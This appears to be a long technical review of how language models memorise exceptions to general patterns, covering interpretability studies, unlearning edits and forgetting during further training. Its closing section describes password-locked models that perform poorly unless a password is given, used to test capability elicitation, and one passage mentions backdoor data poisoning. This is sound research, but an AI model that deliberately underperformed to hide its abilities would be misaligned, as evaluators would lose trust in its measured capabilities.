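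Remembering the true ending should help on this test, which does not require a model to produce an altered one. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning chose the true ending 94% of the time when it was among the options. When the true ending was missing, the most common mistake for most models was to accept a literal paraphrase. The English equivalent would be completing "Actions speak" with "at higher volume compared to speech". Reasoning helped the model reject inexact matches, but it might not help as much against recitation.

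The results on altered mathematics problems are less encouraging. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, a version trained for long reasoning. On 34 altered competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 42.5% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 45.8%. On 50 problems from a second collection, they scored 34.8% and 40.9% respectively. Each figure has an uncertainty of about six or seven points, so the reasoning model may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

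Jang and colleagues also measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. When reasoning models went wrong, their paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution as the reasoning continued. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, but the model reinterpreted this as temporary, which led it back to the familiar problem about a growing population. Each recited step is added to the text the model reads next, so a long chain of reasoning may encourage recitation in the same way as a longer prompt.

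*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports drops of more than 60% on subtly modified problems for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, and finds that long reasoning does not seem to help. In Malek's tests, o3 lost only 13 points. Reasoning helps in some tests, but none of these studies shows that it reliably closes the gap.

The results for the newest models do not settle the question, because Fascendini and colleagues report running all nine models without extended reasoning. They also asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for intermediate steps. Running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same riddles with reasoning switched on would test the question directly.

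### Irregular and invented words

Common irregular verbs should be among the easiest exceptions for a large language model to learn. "Went" is far more frequent than "goed" where either could appear, so the log-loss strongly favours it. Overregularisation is more likely with rare verbs, and a test for it would need to include real irregular verbs across a wide range of frequencies.

Research on invented words addresses a different question, because the model has no memorised answer that a rule could override. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) created new verbs by changing one or two letters in each of 50 irregular English verbs, and asked 28 people for their past tenses. For "veed", they suggested "veeded", "ved" and "vode". A model given "veed" can apply the regular rule or copy a small group of irregular verbs such as "feed".

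*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. Languages with more speakers usually have more text online, so the models may simply have had more practice with them. The test did not measure memorised exceptions.

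### Why observation cannot separate exposure from predictability

A passage that a model recites may have had many exposures, or it may have been easy to predict from the start. If each exposure again adds 0.5 to the margin, a word that starts at −1 and has three exposures ends at +0.5, and so does one that starts at −7 and has fifteen. Greedy decoding produces both, so the output does not show which passage needed more training. Someone who can count the copies still does not know the starting margins.

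Repetition and predictability can both lead a model to recite text, and they tend to occur together because people copy licences, cookie notices and other standard documents that are full of predictable phrases. A graph of recitation against the number of copies may therefore partly reflect differences in the kind of text. For example, Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. The passages with 138 to 158 copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

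A model trained on different data can give a rough estimate of how predictable the passages are. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the passages in Carlini's main sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's recitation seems to come from memory. But GPT-2's training data apparently included some of the same passages, so some of its 6% probably comes from memory too. The comparison is also an average over the sample, so it cannot show whether GPT-Neo memorised a particular passage or predicted it from context.

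Changing the number of copies while keeping the passages the same gives stronger evidence. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web collection with and without duplicate text. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, removing duplicates cut the recitation rate from 3.6% to 1.2%. The passages were no harder to predict than before, so the reduction in copies probably caused the drop. An outside observer cannot make this comparison with a single released model, because it requires a second model trained on the changed data.

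## Where the exception sits inside the network

Researchers who have a model's parameters can check whether it also computes an answer it did not give. Suppose a network writes "paint" after the ladder and the green gloss. The exception may have replaced the pattern in that context, so that the network no longer computes "milk". Alternatively, the network may compute "milk" first and override it in a later layer, or reach "paint" by reusing part of the computation that normally leads to "milk". Overriding and reuse can occur together. Which of these happens affects what further training can do, because a network that still computes "milk" only has to lose the override to return to the pattern.

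### Reading and patching activations

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and the network converts the final list into logits. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion after an earlier layer to show which token has the highest logit at that point. It is less reliable in the first few layers.

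The intermediate numbers are called activations, and *activation patching* tests which of them cause an output. Suppose the logit of "paint" is 10 after the newsletter's text and 2 after an ordinary passage. An experimenter runs the network on the newsletter again but replaces the output of one attention block with that block's output from the ordinary passage. If the logit falls to 4, then (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or a quarter, of the original difference remains. This fraction is called *faithfulness*, and a low value means the block mattered to the output.

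A *circuit* is a small set of connections between components that keeps faithfulness high when the experimenter patches everything else. A network has too many connections to patch one at a time, so most studies estimate each connection's effect from gradients.

### An early account of displacement

The first detailed proposal came from toy models. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress inputs into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each input had 10,000 possible features, nearly all of them zero. Networks trained on a small dataset gave each training example its own direction in the compressed space and represented no general features clearly, while those trained on a large dataset represented about five general features and largely ignored the rest.

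Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, extended the experiment by repeating individual examples in a large dataset. In one run, an example that appeared five times among 30,000 replaced one of the five general features. In the larger datasets, the number of repeats needed for a network to memorise an example grew roughly in proportion to dataset size, whereas Souly and colleagues later found that the number needed for backdoors stayed nearly constant. Near the threshold for memorisation, some networks memorised an example and then lost it before training ended.

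Here a memory does displace a general pattern, but the model has only two numbers to work with, which leaves little room for anything besides the memory. Henighan and colleagues expected their account to be too simple for real models, and later experiments on larger networks found memories that share components with the general pattern.

### Wrong answers built on the right computation

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) planted wrong answers in two tasks with known intermediate steps. In the first, a four-layer transformer added pairs of four-digit numbers. In the second, an eight-layer transformer answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data included the two facts needed to work out the answer, that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. In the main experiments, they replaced 5% of the training answers with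 random wrong ones (2,000 of the 40,000 sums and 320 of the 6,400 questions). After 400 to 600 passes through the data, the networks had memorised nearly all the wrong answers and also answered new examples almost perfectly.

The networks learned the rule before the exceptions, as in Hupkes and colleagues' translation task. By step 4,000, the addition network gave the correct sum for almost all the mislabelled pairs, although it had never seen those answers in training. It began to give the false answers only after about step 5,000.

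The model still computed the correct sums after memorising the false answers. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer. One layer before the end, the leading token was the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled pairs and the false digit for about 10%, close to the rate expected from guessing among the eight possible digits. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained from scratch on the same task, also computed the correct answer before overwriting it with the false one.

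A network may contain the correct answer without using it to produce the wrong one. The relational task allowed a direct test, because a network could memorise a wrong answer to the question about Adam without working out that his mentor is Drew. Du and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the mentor's name from the residual stream, then deleted the directions the classifiers relied on. This substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers, although it harmed correct answers to new questions more. The memorised answers therefore depended partly on the network identifying the mentor, even though memorisation did not strictly require it.

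Du and colleagues also extracted separate circuits for memorised wrong answers and for correct answers to new examples. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the generalisation circuits were largely subsets of the memorisation circuits. This supports the idea that the network adds to its existing computation when it memorises an exception. The evidence is weaker for the addition task, because the memorisation circuit there includes so many of the network's connections that it would contain much of almost any other circuit.

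The networks seem to recall a memorised answer by combining partial evidence from many parts of the input, so losing any one part weakens the memory without removing it. If they instead looked the answer up by one exact key, disabling the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) that carry the key should destroy the memory. In the relational task, disabling the heads that carried out each reasoning step severely damaged correct answers to new questions but did less harm to memorised ones. In the addition task, heads that read the second digit of each number mattered about as much for memorised answers as heads that read the first digit, although the rule depended mostly on the first.

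Du and colleagues describe *outlier heuristics*, in which a network can fit a false answer by making a small exception in a neuron that helps to compute true ones. One false example in the training data was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). Before memorisation, the neuron that mattered most for this example responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it kept roughly the same pattern, but its response to this one pair had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18.

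To test this more widely, they ran the trained network with MLP activations from an earlier checkpoint that had learned the rule but not the false answers. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced memorisation but barely affected performance on new sums. The later changes in those activations were therefore necessary for the false answers but not for the rule.

For these tasks, the results favour a late override that reuses the rule's computation over replacement. By contrast, Doshi and colleagues' modular-addition network seemed to store false sums in units separate from those that computed the rule. It had only one hidden layer, so no later layer could alter a finished answer. Depth may therefore affect how a network stores an exception. Completing a proverb is also less like a calculation than either of Du's tasks, because a model could retrieve "milk" as a single association with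 no intermediate step to reuse.

### Which layers hold memorised labels

Du's networks produced the wrong answer in their last layers, but Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found that early layers usually mattered more for memorising false labels. They randomly changed 15% of the training labels in 12 text-classification tasks and fine-tuned four pre-trained 12-layer models on them. They replaced layers in each fine-tuned model with the same layers from a copy trained on the correct labels, and measured how many of the false labels the model still predicted.

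Replacing any single layer usually reversed less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks examined most closely, full reversal required changing 7 to 10 layers. The internal representations of mislabelled examples also moved gradually from the true class to the false one, beginning in the first layers. Replacing the lower half of the network stopped this movement in every task, while replacing the upper half stopped it in only a few.

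Earlier studies disagreed about which layers store memorised information. Most research on image classifiers pointed to late layers, while studies of facts in language models pointed to early, middle or late ones. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Dankers and Titov checked their own methods by training on a task with false labels while allowing only two known layers to change. Replacing or retraining layers identified the right ones almost every time, but methods using gradients or classifiers trained on the activations ranked a correct layer first in just over 60% of cases.

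Later layers contributed more to memorisation on tasks where a model generalised better to new data. The rank correlation between generalisation and the depth of memorisation was between 0.54 and 0.75 across all the models, depending on the measures used. Du's addition network generalised almost perfectly, so this relationship would predict a late override. If the relationship extends to language modelling, an exception to a very well-learned phrase should also appear late. Haviv and colleagues found that BERT and GPT-2 retrieve idioms in their early layers and become more confident in the later ones, which would allow a later override of "milk".

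The two studies also measured different things. The logit lens shows at which layer an answer becomes readable, while replacing a layer tests whether the network needs that layer. An early layer might recognise the ladder and the green gloss, and a later one might make "paint" more likely. Replacing either could remove the exception, though neither would hold all of it. Replacement is therefore better at ruling a layer out than at proving that the memory is stored there.

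### Removing rarely used directions

A network can be divided into directions within its weight matrices as well as into layers. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) ranks these directions by *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move along a direction. A memorised example has high curvature along the directions it depends on, because a small change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation.

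Averaging over many examples reverses the relationship. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage and zero for the other 999,999, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.001 and 1. Directions used for individual memorised passages therefore have lower average curvature than directions shared by many examples.

Computing every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximated them with a method called K-FAC. They recorded the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens, then found the main directions of each. An input direction with strength μ and an output direction with strength λ together define one direction in the weights, with an estimated curvature of λμ. The researchers kept the directions with the highest estimated curvature, enough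 to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers.

The edit cut exact recitation of the last 48 tokens from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorised passages from the training data, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on historical quotations, which were not used to tune the method. A rival method that learns to forget a chosen set of passages left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average log-loss) from 19.0 to 22.8. Its effect on other abilities varied widely.

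| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The mathematical errors were often in the arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether arithmetic suffers because the model has memorised sums or because exact calculation needs specialised directions that are rarely used for other text. Low curvature therefore identifies rarely used directions, and other things besides memorised text depend on them.

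Curvature may not be essential to the effect, either. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of the weight matrices in layer 21 without measuring curvature, reduced recitation in the same model to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after that edit and 39.6% after the simpler one.

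Most recited passages agree with general patterns, so their loss is weak evidence about exceptions. Merullo and colleagues tested exceptions more directly by training an image classifier with random wrong labels on 10% of its pictures, then removing low-curvature directions from its first and last layers. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, while the share of those pictures it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had never seen the correct labels for the mislabelled pictures, so it must have learned the general pattern as well as the exceptions.

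This fits Du's results if damage to the rule also damages the exception, but the rule can survive without the exception. Du's networks needed parts of the rule's computation to reproduce false answers, and Huang and colleagues had argued that verbatim memorisation is hard to prevent because it is entangled with general language modelling. But the image classifier lost its exceptions and kept the rule. The loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2 shows that the separation is incomplete in a language model.

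According to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, memories may be scattered across layers and still share a region of the curvature ranking. A researcher could therefore find that memorisation is localised to a type of direction but not to a layer.

The edit may also have suppressed the passages without erasing them. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memorised text completely, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

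### A recalled fact against the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) followed two competing answers through a network, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Like the memo trap, this sets memory against the prompt, but the logit difference between the two answers works in the same way as the margin.

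In GPT-2 small, "Google" or its equivalent scored higher than the true answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The logits of both answers rose through the network, and a clear gap between them appeared after the fifth of its 12 layers. Attention blocks contributed more to this gap than MLP blocks did. The most active attention heads all attended to the position of the contrary word, and those that favoured the true answer worked mainly by lowering the logit of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues could strengthen the true answer considerably by increasing a few attention values.

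Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a problem with the data. The prompts should have included only facts that the model gets right when nothing contradicts them, but GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000. After they corrected this, the main findings held in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. Turning the second sentence into a question also markedly lowered the contrary word's logit, so some of its advantage came from simple repetition.

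Attention may not be as important in the newsletter case. "Google" is already in the prompt, and attention is the part of the network that can retrieve it. "Paint" might not appear in the newsletter before the proverb, in which case the model would have to produce it from its parameters. An answer can win because the network suppresses the competing answer, so an experimenter should record both logits as well as the margin between them.

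### Starting a recitation and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (L2M2 workshop, 2025), Lasy, Knees and Woltran looked for the point at which recitation begins. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M recites perfectly and shortened each prompt until the model's output departed from the passage. In one passage, a full stop follows "South Korean fencer", but with the shorter prompt the model produced "who" instead.

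To make the model choose the memorised token, the researchers patched in activations from a similar, unmemorised sentence that it would also continue with that token. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, reproduced almost the whole effect. They then compared prompts that included the memorised token with prompts that included the model's own choice instead. Here, 14 connections were enough to control whether the model continued the memorised passage.

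The larger circuit also worked on the second task, where patching it reduced the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 12%. The 14-connection circuit worked poorly on the first task. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a recitation can also sustain it, but that others can only sustain it.

The evidence that these connections retrieve memories is weaker than the circuits' small size suggests. The activations that produced the full stop came from a sentence the model had not memorised, so the larger circuit may simply favour a full stop over "who". Both circuits also failed when Lasy and colleagues patched in zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired prompts. Their gradient method only approximates direct patching, and they tested one small model.

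Patching the smaller circuit also blocked recitation of other kinds of text. Accuracy on memorised tokens fell from 77.6% to 10.2% for computer code and from 90.5% to 4.5% for web pages. Attempts to induce recitation of these texts had much less effect. Many kinds of damage can stop a model from producing the right token, but starting a recitation requires information specific to the passage. An intervention that blocks an exception therefore shows that the model needed the component to produce the exception, but not that the component stored it.

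Stoehr and colleagues changed the weights most closely linked to memorised passages and found those passages hard to corrupt. Lasy and colleagues, who later studied the same model, contrast this with their own result and suggest that a small circuit triggers recitation while the text is stored more widely across the network. If so, a little further training could suppress an exception by disabling its trigger, leaving most of the stored information in place. Dankers and Titov similarly warn that a local edit can correct a model's output without erasing what it memorised. Measuring how quickly the edited model relearns the exception would test whether the information is still there.

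## Further training without the exception

If later training data leaves out the newsletter, no gradient directly reinforces the exception or opposes it as a counterexample would. The exception can still fade. Updates for other texts may change parameters that the exception also uses, an effect known as *interference*. Weight decay shrinks all parameters, including those that store the exception. Each batch is also a random sample, so its update contains noise, and over many steps this noise moves parameters that the average update would not change.

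### The two-weight model after removal

With 1,000 regular examples, 20 exposures and λ = 1, the two-weight model settled at a shared weight s of 4.58 and a specific weight c of 5.54, so the exception won by a margin of about 1. If the 20 exceptions now disappear and training continues, the quantity to minimise becomes

n·ln(1 + e^(−s)) + (λ/2)(s² + c²).

The loss no longer contains c, so only decay acts on the specific weight, which shrinks exponentially. The shared weight rises and settles at 5.25 because the exceptions no longer pull it down. The table shows both weights under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, at which decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step.

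| Steps after removal | Specific weight left | Shared weight s | Margin | Probability of "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.58 | +1.0 | 0.72 |
| 110 | 89% | 4.96 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 690 | 50% | 5.24 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 2,300 | 10% | 5.25 | −4.7 | 0.01 |

The pattern outweighs the exception again in that context after about 110 steps, when about nine tenths of the specific weight remains. That fraction does not depend much on how fast the shared weight, s, moves. The pattern and the exception would tie with 83% of the specific weight left if s stayed at 4.58, and with 95% left if s jumped to 5.25 at once.

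The exception can lose even without decay. If decay stops when the exceptions disappear, the specific weight stays at 5.54, but the ordinary documents keep raising the shared weight. After about 160 steps the shared weight overtakes the specific weight, which suppresses the exception without erasing it.

The remaining specific weight makes relearning fast. If the 20 exceptions return to the training data when half of that weight is gone, the margin rises back to zero in about 150 steps, compared with about 320 for a model that has learned the pattern equally well but has no specific weight. If they return just after the tie, relearning takes hardly any steps.

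If the later data includes neither the newsletter nor any other document with the proverb, decay shrinks both weights at the same rate. The margin falls towards zero but never becomes negative, so "paint" stays ahead. In this model, the exception loses only if later training keeps strengthening the pattern.

### Fast suppression and slow erosion

The two-weight model has no noise, and it has only one specific weight, so it can't be used to study how a network's internal representations change. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both noise and representations in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar. A top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of which expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six alternative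 expansions, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so every sequence has exactly one structure.

Luo and colleagues trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of each symbol's six expansions and continued training for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only the other three. They did not penalise the models for using a deleted expansion or mix in any of the old data.

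The researchers measured behaviour by sampling sequences from the network and counting how often it used deleted rules. They measured what it still represented by taking a sequence made with kept rules, swapping one rule for a deleted synonym, and comparing the network's activations before and after the swap. If the activations hardly change, the network still represents the two rules as synonyms. They also tested whether the network could predict the last token correctly when the earlier tokens contained deleted rules.

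The network soon stopped using the deleted rules, whose share fell from one half to nearly zero at every level of the grammar, starting with the lowest. This took time roughly proportional to r^(ℓ/2), where r is the number of expansions kept per symbol and ℓ is the level of the rule. With three kept, the top level should take about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower change at higher levels to a weaker training signal, because a higher rule has a weaker statistical link to any single token. Their mathematical argument treats the network as linear, which works only for the bottom level, so they leave the pattern at higher levels partly unexplained.

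The activations barely changed while this happened. The network could still use deleted rules in the context to predict what came next, although it rarely generated them. Both abilities deteriorated together, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Including deleted rules in a prompt did not make the network generate them again, so a prompt full of them would not have revealed how much it retained.

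### Why the learning rate matters twice

Luo and colleagues propose that a steady push in one direction causes the suppression, while accumulated noise causes the later loss. The two effects should depend on the learning rate in different ways. Adam, the optimiser they used, rescales each update so that a parameter moves by about the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, a parameter that always moves in the same direction has travelled about ηt, while one that moves in random directions has typically ended up only about η√t from where it started, because most of its steps cancel.

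Suppose a parameter has to move by 0.01 and each step moves it by 0.0001. A steady push takes 100 steps, but random noise takes about 10,000. The number of steps is proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for noise, where η is the learning rate, so tripling the learning rate cuts the first to a third and the second to about a ninth.

The experiments matched this prediction at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. When Luo and colleagues multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, the three curves for suppression coincided. To make the curves for the internal representations coincide, they had to multiply the number of steps by the square of the learning rate.

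A second test removed most of the continued training pressure against the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest logit. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, as expected, but their representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. The continued pressure therefore did not destroy the representations.

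Weight decay moves the parameters towards zero and so away from their pre-trained values. When it acted faster than the noise, it sped up this slow loss of representations. A pull towards the pre-trained values delayed the loss, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Both act over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a coefficient λ of 0.1. Neither changed how quickly the network stopped using the deleted rules, so even if a developer kept a model close to its old weights, the old behaviour could still disappear from its output.

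### What relearning speed reveals

Luo and colleagues also switched training back to the full grammar at various points and counted the steps until the deleted rules reappeared at nearly their original rate. After the fast suppression but before the slow loss, the network relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning, and by the end only the top level was still quicker to relearn.

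The bottom level was an exception throughout. A new network learned that level's rules in very few steps, but the fine-tuned network always took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. A test based only on relearning speed would count these rules as erased even while the activations still represented them. Relearning at the other levels also began to slow down before the representations deteriorated. Slow relearning can therefore mean that a rule is deeply suppressed rather than erased. A fairer comparison for the newsletter would use a model that was not trained on it but gives "paint" an equally low margin. These relearning results come from a single run.

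Luo and colleagues found a similar separation with natural text. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then continued with English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, but its ability to represent French sentences declined only after about 100. When French returned to the training data at step 100, the model recovered it almost immediately. When French returned after 1,000 steps or more, relearning it took nearly as long as for a model trained only on English. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which share much less structure.

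The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code that used only one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar separation only in some cases.

### From deleted rules to a single exception

These experiments all remove a rule, a language or a formatting style rather than an individual exception. The network had seen each deleted rule in a vast number of sequences before fine-tuning, whereas it may have seen the newsletter only a few times. Synonyms of a deleted rule also remain in use, which may help preserve the mechanism for interpreting it, but the ladder and the green gloss may have no such support.

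The fast suppression may not carry over either. After the deletion, the same contexts still appeared, with the remaining expansions in places where deleted ones could have stood. The new data therefore steadily trained the model against the deleted rules, much as counterexamples would. If the newsletter has its own context, later training never includes that context. "Milk" can become the model's output there again only through parameters that the newsletter shares with ordinary uses of the proverb, as in the two-weight model, so the exception might last longer in the output than a deleted rule does.

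### How long individual texts last

In an early experiment, reported in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) presented 600 recent sentences to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J three times each, then continued training it on sentences from news articles. He prompted the model with the first half of each original sentence and measured how closely its continuation matched the second half. Accuracy dropped sharply over the first ten or so updates, then declined slowly. After 100,000 updates, the model still recalled some sentences almost perfectly.

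Recall was worse for sequences of random words, falling to chance after about ten updates, but the model still assigned a higher probability to the random sequences it had been trained on than to new ones. Each word of such a sequence contradicts ordinary patterns of language, and each update on the news articles strengthened those patterns.

Texts that contradict a general pattern are not always easily forgotten, however. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group that measured priming, reports tests on five short paragraphs of strange facts. One claims that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. Each paragraph contains four or five unusual keywords, such as "Uranus" and "79", where ordinary knowledge predicts something else. For comparison, the researchers wrote a mundane paragraph that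 used the same keywords sensibly, and a jumbled version of the strange one.

Sun and colleagues inserted these texts while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google language model, on ordinary questions and answers. After the model had seen the texts for the last time, they continued fine-tuning it and tracked how well it predicted the keywords. It forgot both the mundane and the jumbled versions much faster than the strange facts. They report that the strange facts lasted tens of thousands of steps, although most of their results cover about 10,000.

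The number of presentations affected how much the model retained. After 10, 50 or 200 presentations, it forgot quickly at first, then more slowly, and it still retained some of the main keywords after 10,000 steps. When the fact appeared only once every 1,200 steps, the effect of each presentation lasted until the next, and the model eventually predicted the keywords perfectly. PaLM models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters and a Gemma model also showed this long retention.

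Surprise alone cannot explain this, because the words of a jumbled paragraph are also very improbable. Coherence may help, since Orhan's model also retained sentences better than random words. The mundane paragraphs may have faded sooner because their keywords were less surprising and so caused smaller updates. With only five strange facts, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Sun and colleagues found signs that later training hardly interfered with the facts. They compared the direction of the total update from learning one fact with the direction of the update from fine-tuning on questions and answers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.003. It was 0.88 between the updates from two successive blocks of ten presentations of the fact. The memory also depended on relatively few parameters. Undoing the smallest 90% of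 the fact's parameter changes left the memory in place, while undoing the largest 20% removed it.

These conditions favoured the strange facts. Most experiments used batches of two, so each presentation of a strange fact supplied half of the training signal at that step. The later data were ordinary questions and answers, which rarely mention where mammals came from, so they did little to strengthen the competing pattern. If further training contained thousands of documents with the proverb, the memorised "paint" might not last as long.

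### Facts written one after another

Later training interferes much more when it consists of other surprising facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, they repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats. In the other, they used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

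After the twentieth fact, a model that had learned every fact from repeated statements answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for a model that had learned from varied examples. A further experiment separated the training of the original fact from that of the next ten.

| Training of the original fact | Correct answers after ten repeated-statement facts | Correct answers after ten varied-example facts |
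|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the original fact depended far more on how it learned the later facts than on how it had learned the original one, which made almost no difference. This supports the idea that interference caused the losses. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the size of the updates, and repeated statements moved the weights further than varied examples did. The varied examples may therefore have preserved earlier facts partly because they changed the model less.

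Even when the model failed every question about a fact, much of what it had learned could remain. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact, on a scale where 0 was the value in the original model and 1 was the value just after learning. Over three runs with repeated statements, 54 facts ended with no correct answers, but their median score was 0.69. At that score, if learning a fact had raised its log-probability by 10 nats, about 6.9 nats of the gain would remain, but another answer could still be more probable.

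In about 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. (This percentage matches the retained likelihood by coincidence.) In these cases, a later exception had spread to questions where it did not belong, as in the priming experiments.

These results are compatible with the strange fact's long survival in PaLM. After teaching the model that fact, Sun and colleagues trained it on varied data and measured the probability of the fact's keywords in the original wording. O'Neill and colleagues followed each fact with training on more invented facts, and tested the model with new questions. A model can answer a new question with the general pattern instead of the fact and still give the fact's original wording a much higher probability than it did before learning the fact.

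O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of a single sentence is indirect evidence that a fact survives, and they did not show that the model could recover the forgotten answers. The sequence of updates also lowered the model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, so some failures may reflect broader damage. Training on short declarative statements might make similar statements more likely even if the model retained none of the specific facts.

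Comparing models with and without past exposure avoids that last problem. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models to associate names with email addresses, then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. An update based on associations that the model itself generated then raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had learned the addresses. The same update produced no gain in a matched model that had never seen them, so the first model must have retained something that the second lacked.

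Email addresses can often be guessed from names, though, so the update may have helped the model combine a general pattern with what it partly remembered. Recovery was much weaker for random associations, which are closer to memorised exceptions, and also after training designed to remove the information. Li and colleagues do not claim that the model had kept each association intact.

### Whether a few examples release older behaviour

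Training a model on a few examples of a behaviour can sometimes weaken that behaviour on other prompts. The clearest case involves password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and poorly otherwise. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses them to test whether fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities. When researchers trained such models further on a few more poor answers to prompts without the password, the models performed better on other prompts without it.

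One explanation is that the model comes to treat those few examples as exceptions. During locking, poor answers appeared across a wide range of prompts, so a general rule was the simplest way to fit them. When training narrows to two or three prompts, the model can fit the same answers by memorising them. It no longer needs the general rule, and its older ability returns on other prompts. If this is right, training on more examples should weaken the effect, because a large set is harder to treat as a list of exceptions, and the experiments found that it did.

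The researchers who found the effect doubted that this explains much. The new examples agree with the general rule the model has already learned, so the explanation still needs a reason why training on them would make the model forget that rule. Without one, it adds little to the observation that fine-tuned models can lose recent training and keep what they learned in pre-training. A defender can reply that the return of older, better answers is different from ordinary forgetting, which would leave the model with no good answer.

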